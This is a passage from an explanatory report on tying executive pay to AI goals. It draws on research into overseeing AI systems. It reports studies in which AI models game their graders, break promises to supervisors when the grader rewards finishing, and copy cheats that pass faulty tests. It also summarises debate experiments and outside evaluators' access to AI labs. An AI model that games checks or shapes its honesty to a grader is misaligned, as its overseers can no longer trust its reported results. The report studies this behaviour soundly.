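Many companies adopted clawbacks voluntarily before the rule existed, so researchers could compare them with companies that didn't. Early studies found that adopters later restated their accounts less often and that investors trusted their earnings more. In 2012 Denis pointed out that fewer restatements might not mean fewer errors, because managers who would lose pay after a restatement have a motive to avoid announcing one, and auditors may look less hard for errors at a company with a clawback.

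*Substitution between Real and Accruals-Based Earnings Management after Voluntary Adoption* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2015) tested whether managers at these companies changed how they managed earnings. The study paired 236 companies that adopted clawbacks between 2005 and 2009 with 236 that had none but were similar in size, growth, profitability and governance. It then estimated how far each company's accruals and spending departed from its industry's norm. The figures below are averages, as a percentage of the company's assets.

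| | Adopters, before | Adopters, after | Similar companies, before | Similar companies, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual accruals, where they raised profit | 7.4% | 5.5% | 7.6% | 7.4% |
| Research, advertising and overheads, compared with the normal level | 2.8% above | 0.9% below | 5.2% above | 4.5% above |

After companies adopted clawbacks, they relied less on accounting choices to raise profit and more on spending cuts. About 58% of adopters made this shift, compared with 30% of similar non-adopters. Total earnings management did not fall and may have risen slightly. Adopters that relied more on business decisions such as spending cuts had higher profits and share returns for a while, but both fell back within three years.

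The shift came mainly from fast-growing companies and those with many short-term investors, where missing an earnings target hurts most. Chan and colleagues found no clear shift at the others. Companies chose whether to adopt clawbacks, and matching can't remove every difference between those that did and those that didn't. Mandatory clawbacks could therefore have different effects. Spending less on research may also sometimes be good management.

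In the model in *Clawbacks and Earnings Management*, a manager who would report honestly under a weak clawback may manipulate earnings under a stronger one. One possible reason comes from an older model by Ewert and Wagenhofer, which Chan and colleagues cite. When accounting becomes more reliable, boards base more pay on it, so managers gain more from raising the reported figure in ways that auditors won't question.

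These findings suggest that a clawback tied to an AI goal would discourage staff from relabelling log entries, though it might push them towards real but pointless activity, such as splitting claims, which a recount can't detect. A clawback therefore works better alongside a cost condition or a power to cut the award for poor results.

### Should there be an AI metric at all?

Most companies have no AI goal in executive pay, and most that do make AI part of a broader goal or an individual assessment.

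Boards have the strongest case for tying pay to an explicit metric when the work has to come well before the profit, especially if the executive may retire before benefiting from the savings. With an explicit goal, the executive knows what the board wants, and a written definition lets someone recount the result and calculate how much pay to recover. But these advantages depend on a number that an outsider can test and that is hard to raise without doing useful work. Multitask theory implies that even with an accurate count, paying for adoption can do harm if it draws effort away from choosing where AI is useful.

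Pearl Meyer suggests moving goals from building skills to adoption, then to business impact and financial results. A committee can enforce this by giving an adoption goal an end date. Otherwise, the company may still be paying executives for logins years after it adopts the software.

Judging AI within broader goals suits companies where it is one part of a larger change. If an insurer redesigns its forms, merges two offices and introduces AI in the same year, any figure for AI's share of the benefit would be partly invented. The committee can also consider things that are hard to count, such as whether management stopped a failing project early. A specialty insurance company in Haggerty's examples includes AI in its annual bonus through goals for efficiency and technology deployment.

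Haggerty advises that if a company can't measure AI results credibly, a qualitative assessment may be better in the near term. That is reasonable for an individual executive whose work directors can observe, but directors without a reliable number may rely even more on management's account of what happened. Executives met every ESG goal at about three-quarters of companies, and loosely worded AI goals could lead to similarly near-automatic payouts. Pay based on a judgment is also hard to claw back, because nobody can recalculate the judgment. This approach works best when the committee writes down beforehand what would count as failure and hears from people outside the executive's team.

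The remaining option is to set no AI goal and base pay on profit, margins and the share price. Auditors check profit, Rule 10D-1 covers pay based on it, and the company avoids paying twice for the same improvement. Executives can also drop a failing AI project without losing a bonus. This option works best when the benefits of AI should show up in the accounts within the award period, or when executives hold enough shares that later profits matter to them.

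The main weakness of tying pay to profit is that profit depends on much besides AI. An insurer's profit depends far more on storms than on its claims software, so executives would see little connection between their work on AI and their pay. Annual profit goals may also encourage them to put off AI spending. Long-term share awards reduce that problem, and Kaplan expects that AI's effect on forecasting may push companies back towards share-price measures. But executives can temporarily lift a share price by exaggerating what their AI does, so share awards work better if executives have to hold the shares for several years.

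For a company that uses AI mainly in its own operations, it is usually best to start without a separate AI metric in executive pay. Haggerty reports that 77% of organizations had not scaled AI across the enterprise, so many would be setting targets before they knew which uses were worth expanding. A committee that wants an AI goal should be able to name a benefit that its financial measures would miss or show too late, and someone outside management who can check the figure. If it can't, the money is better left in the profit bonus or in shares.

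## How does this compare with supervising an AI system that knows more than its supervisor?

Companies that build AI systems have a similar problem to compensation committees. They reward a system for results they can measure, but the system may be better at the work than the people judging it, and a high score doesn't prove that the work was good. *Scalable oversight* is research on how people can supervise AI systems whose work they cannot fully judge. Some of it borrows from the economics of principals and agents, and some of its experiments used human judges, so directors can learn from those parts fairly directly. Other results carry over only loosely, because AI systems differ from executives.

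### Rewards as incomplete contracts

Developers train many AI systems by reinforcement learning. The system attempts a task many times, a grader (often another program) scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. *Reward hacking* means that the system scores well without doing what its developers intended. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) describes an early example in which OpenAI trained a system on a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points. The system learned to circle a few targets that gave points and never finished the race. The points were genuine, just as the log entries are genuine when an insurer files one claim as two.

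Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist, and Hadfield, who works in law and economics, compare an AI system's reward to a contract. Nobody can write a complete contract, which would set the pay for everything a person might do in every circumstance, because people can't foresee every case, drafting takes time, and a court can't verify everything that matters. Rewards for AI systems have gaps for similar reasons. Developers overlook a side effect, or know what they want but have no method for training it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that developers will routinely get rewards wrong and should look for the best incomplete reward, since a perfect one isn't available.

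Contracts between people work because law and custom fill their gaps. If a farmer promises 100 pounds of peas for next Tuesday and a hurricane destroys the crop, both sides understand that the promise did not cover hurricanes. An executive paid for automation likewise knows that the board didn't mean to count claims that a clerk corrected, even if the award doesn't mention them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want researchers to build AI systems that can fill gaps in the same way.

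They also note that people bring their own aims to a job, so a principal has to pay them to put the principal's aims first, whereas an AI system gets its goal from its designers, so in principle the two have no conflict. A conflict arises when the reward the designers wrote differs from what they wanted. Principal-agent theory therefore helps with that difference, without assuming that the software wants money or leisure.

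### Does debate help a judge who knows less?

One proposal for scalable oversight is to have two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a judge who knows less than either. The hope is that exposing a false argument is easier than defending one.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues tested this with questions about stories. Both AI systems had read the story, but the judge had not. The judge saw their arguments, along with quotations that software had checked against the text, and chose between two answers.

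| Judge | Accuracy without help | Accuracy after a debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 88% |
| Weaker AI models | 48% | 76% |

A judge who guesses between two answers is right half the time, so the weaker models had been doing no better than chance. If judges either knew the answer or guessed, the human judges knew about 20% of the answers without a debate and about 76% after one. Even after a debate, they got about one in eight questions wrong.

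Khan and colleagues also found that when they selected for more persuasive debaters, human judges became more accurate. That is some comfort to directors who fear that the better speaker will win. But both debaters had read the same story, and software flagged any quotation they invented.

In 2024, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that AI judges did better after a debate than after hearing a single AI adviser. Compared with judges who answered the question alone, debate clearly helped when the debaters had a text the judge lacked, but results were mixed on tasks such as mathematics, where the judge lacked skill rather than information. In 2025, Rahman and colleagues had people judge disputed claims about Covid-19, on which many already held strong opinions. People were about 10% more accurate after a debate than after hearing a single adviser, but the gain was much smaller for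 those who started out sceptical of mainstream views.

In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Engels and colleagues studied how oversight changes as the gap in ability grows. They had AI models of different strengths play four oversight games, including debate, and rated the models on a scale like the one used in chess, where a player 400 points behind expects to score about one point in eleven games. From the results, they estimated how often oversight would succeed against a system 400 points stronger than its overseer, with a well-chosen chain of intermediate systems, each supervising the next. The estimate was 52% for debate and below 14% for the other three games. These extrapolations from games could be far off for real work, but they suggest that debate can't be relied on to close a very large gap.

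A board that has a second team argue against management's case is using this kind of debate. The experiments support giving both sides the same records and checking what they quote. They give less support for debating questions that depend on technical skill, such as whether a new model's design will work.

### Models that follow the grader

A system can score highly because it does what its developers want, or because it does whatever it expects the grader to reward. Its behaviour looks the same in both cases as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models, found a way to tell the two kinds of system apart.

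Researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one reinforcement learning run, before any safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained each copy further on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that prefers honesty. The other copy's documents described a grader that rewards honesty and a leadership that prefers finishing the task. The researchers put these descriptions in training documents instead of the model's instructions because a capable model may recognise such a statement in its instructions as a test.

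Each copy then faced a coding task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to its supervisor. The researchers' measure was

sensitivity to the grader = (share of broken promises when the grader rewards finishing) − (share when the grader rewards honesty)

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
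| Later in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later version's honesty depended almost entirely on what it had learned about the grader. Højmark and colleagues found a similar but uneven upward trend on coding tasks where the grader and the users differed only in the style they preferred. Sensitivity to other authorities barely changed over the run. They also measured versions of an open model that had already learned to cheat on tests during training. These shifted towards the grader's preference by 86 points on average, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

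The experiment tested one family of models without the safety training that released models receive, so 87% is not a forecast for the AI agents a company buys, but the underlying difficulty is general. An executive who wants useful AI and an executive who wants the bonus will do much the same things as long as raising the metric also helps the company. Directors find out which kind they have when the metric and the company's interest conflict, for example when merging five weak AI agents into one good one would lower the count.

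### A cheat that passes the check

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on AI agents working in teams. The 20,111 agents, built on six leading models, received programming problems, each with a faulty test that correct code could not pass. The instructions forbade tricks to get past the test, so an honest agent had to submit code that failed or report the fault. Each team's shared record showed its members' earlier code and often whether that code had passed the test.

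Few AI agents cheated when they worked alone (7% in the first experiment), but more did when a teammate set the example. The figures below come from separate experiments, so small differences between rows mean little.

| What the AI agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A cheat that the check had accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
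| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |

The reviewer in the last row approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet a third of the AI agents still copied what they had seen. Vaid gives two explanations. Agents may treat an accepted cheat as permission, or they may learn from it a working method for a test that honest code can't pass. Both probably contribute. Changing only the label made a large difference, which suggests that permission matters, but in one experiment most agents also copied a cheat labelled rejected, which suggests that they were learning the method too.

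Warnings worked much better before approval than after it. When an honest teammate posted that the test was faulty and the trick broke the rules, 20% cheated if the record didn't say whether the check had accepted the cheat. When the record showed that the check had accepted it, 82% cheated despite the same warning.

The models differed a great deal. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid mentions a study by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats more often than an OpenAI model, so the ranking may depend on the set-up. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem, so the results can't show how often such cheating happens in a company.

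The comparison matters directly to companies that use teams of AI agents. Suppose an insurer's AI agents can see how earlier claims ended, and one of them closes a claim by sending the customer a form letter. If the system logs that claim as settled, other agents may copy the letter. The automation rate would then rise, and an executive could report it to the board in good faith. The board could discover the error by calling customers, but not by checking the log.

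The lesson is only an analogy for managers, though psychologists have separate evidence that people break rules more readily after they see others do it. A committee that pays one division head for splitting claims in two shows the others how to do it and that the board tolerates it. The committee would do better to write into the award beforehand that split claims count once.

### Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

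In autumn 2026, AI developers themselves faced scrutiny from outsiders who knew less than they did. Anthropic and OpenAI, which make Claude and ChatGPT, publish claims about how safe their systems are and how fast they are improving them, but outsiders lack the data to test those claims. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" and cited the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. OpenAI's Sam Altman made a similar promise that month.

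Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that staff from METR, the nonprofit that ran the programmer trials, had started work. It says evaluators need expertise and should not hold shares in the company or depend on it for money. METR's earlier *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it, although it did neither. The new arrangement has no veto, according to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026).

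The first report under the closer access concerned a claim much like those in AI bonus plans. In August Anthropic had said publicly that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the confidential version put the central estimate just below two, with a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in that version. The public statement was true, but "about two" would have been more informative.

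METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They interviewed Anthropic employees about fifteen times and reviewed internal data on computing, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low. It also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

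Readers can't judge how METR reached its conclusions because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to keep confidential information from other AI developers. METR could still tell readers that evidence had been removed and which conclusions depended on it, while Frank's checker told JPMorgan less.

OpenAI's programme is narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (16 November) names four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI can ask them to delay publication. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe some of the other terms, and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes more of Apollo's terms.

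| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Employee-like | Selected models, data and staff, for four months | A handful of models and selected tests, for six weeks |
| What the company can remove | Any non-public information | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable | Non-public information, on request |
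| Other limits on publishing | None known | Needs OpenAI's formal confirmation, or independent proof, to use what employees say | No results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| What the evaluator can disclose | That cuts were made, and whether conclusions depended on them | How cuts or refused confirmations limit its conclusions | Requests for access that OpenAI declined, and whether restrictions affected conclusions |

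Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), critics complain that evaluators can't read OpenAI's internal chat and must involve the company to have substantive conversations with staff who aren't pre-approved. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work, that evaluators can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

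Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one, because it has too few staff and Anthropic can end its access at will. METR had disclosed that some of its people have close social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. An accountant with such ties to a company might have to decline to audit it.

The objection has force because, as in Gujarat before the audit reform, the party under inspection picks the inspector. METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models, which removes the most obvious pressure, but continued access is valuable to an evaluator. METR's record weakens the objection, however. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion and that the company's survey of staff about their AI use was weak evidence. METR kept its access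 afterward.

A compensation committee is better placed than the public to get a full report. Anthropic and OpenAI can justify cutting a public report on the grounds that competitors would read it, but an executive has no such reason to cut a report for directors, who already have a duty to keep company information confidential. OpenAI's arrangement with Transluce reflects this, since the full version goes to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The rule on employees' statements would be a poor one for a board to copy, because employees who knew that someone had relabelled claims would have little reason to speak if management had to confirm whatever they told the checker.

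### What an executive can't do, and what software can't lose

A tester can give an AI system the same customer claim fifty times, changing only the customer's address, and see whether the answer changes. A board cannot rerun an executive's year, so it needs comparison groups as a substitute when it judges an AI project. It also cannot see how the same chief executive would have behaved if told something different about the bonus.

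Researchers can also see some of what happens inside an AI system. Vaid trained a detector on the internal activity of a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, to pick up signs that the model had registered cheating as allowed. On a scale where 0 meant working alone and 1 meant having explicit permission, the model scored 0.49 after a labelled cheat that was accepted and 0.35 after the same cheat without labels. The margins of error overlap, so the difference may be due to chance. Models also write out reasoning that people can read, but like an executive's explanation, it can omit what drove the behaviour.

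Punishment can deter an executive from lying because the executive could lose unpaid shares, a career or, in a case like Javice's, seven years to prison. An AI system has no pay to return and no reputation to protect. Developers correct it by retraining it, and Højmark and colleagues warn that this may only teach it what the grader rewards in one more setting. Clawbacks therefore make sense for the executive who deploys an AI system but not for the system itself.

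These differences determine how far each finding applies to AI. The Gujarat results apply to AI laboratories as evidence, not just as an analogy, because a laboratory is a company whose staff benefit from a friendly inspector. Multitask theory's main lesson, that rewarding the measured part of a job can lead to neglect of the rest, also applies to a badly chosen training reward. Its formula for the best bonus does not apply, because it depends on a person's dislike of risk and hard work.

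The debate experiments with human judges are also relevant to directors, who likewise have to decide between two accounts from better-informed sources. The figures on broken promises and copied cheating describe particular models, so a board has no reason to think that 94% of its managers would follow a bad example, or that a manager would respond to a warning as software does.

Directors can apply the research most directly to the AI systems their company runs. For example, an insurer can keep 200 old claims for which its own staff have settled the correct outcome, and test its AI agents on them after every change of model or scoring rule. If the reported automation rate rises while the share of correct outcomes on those claims falls, the agents may be closing more claims but handling them less well, possibly without the executive knowing.
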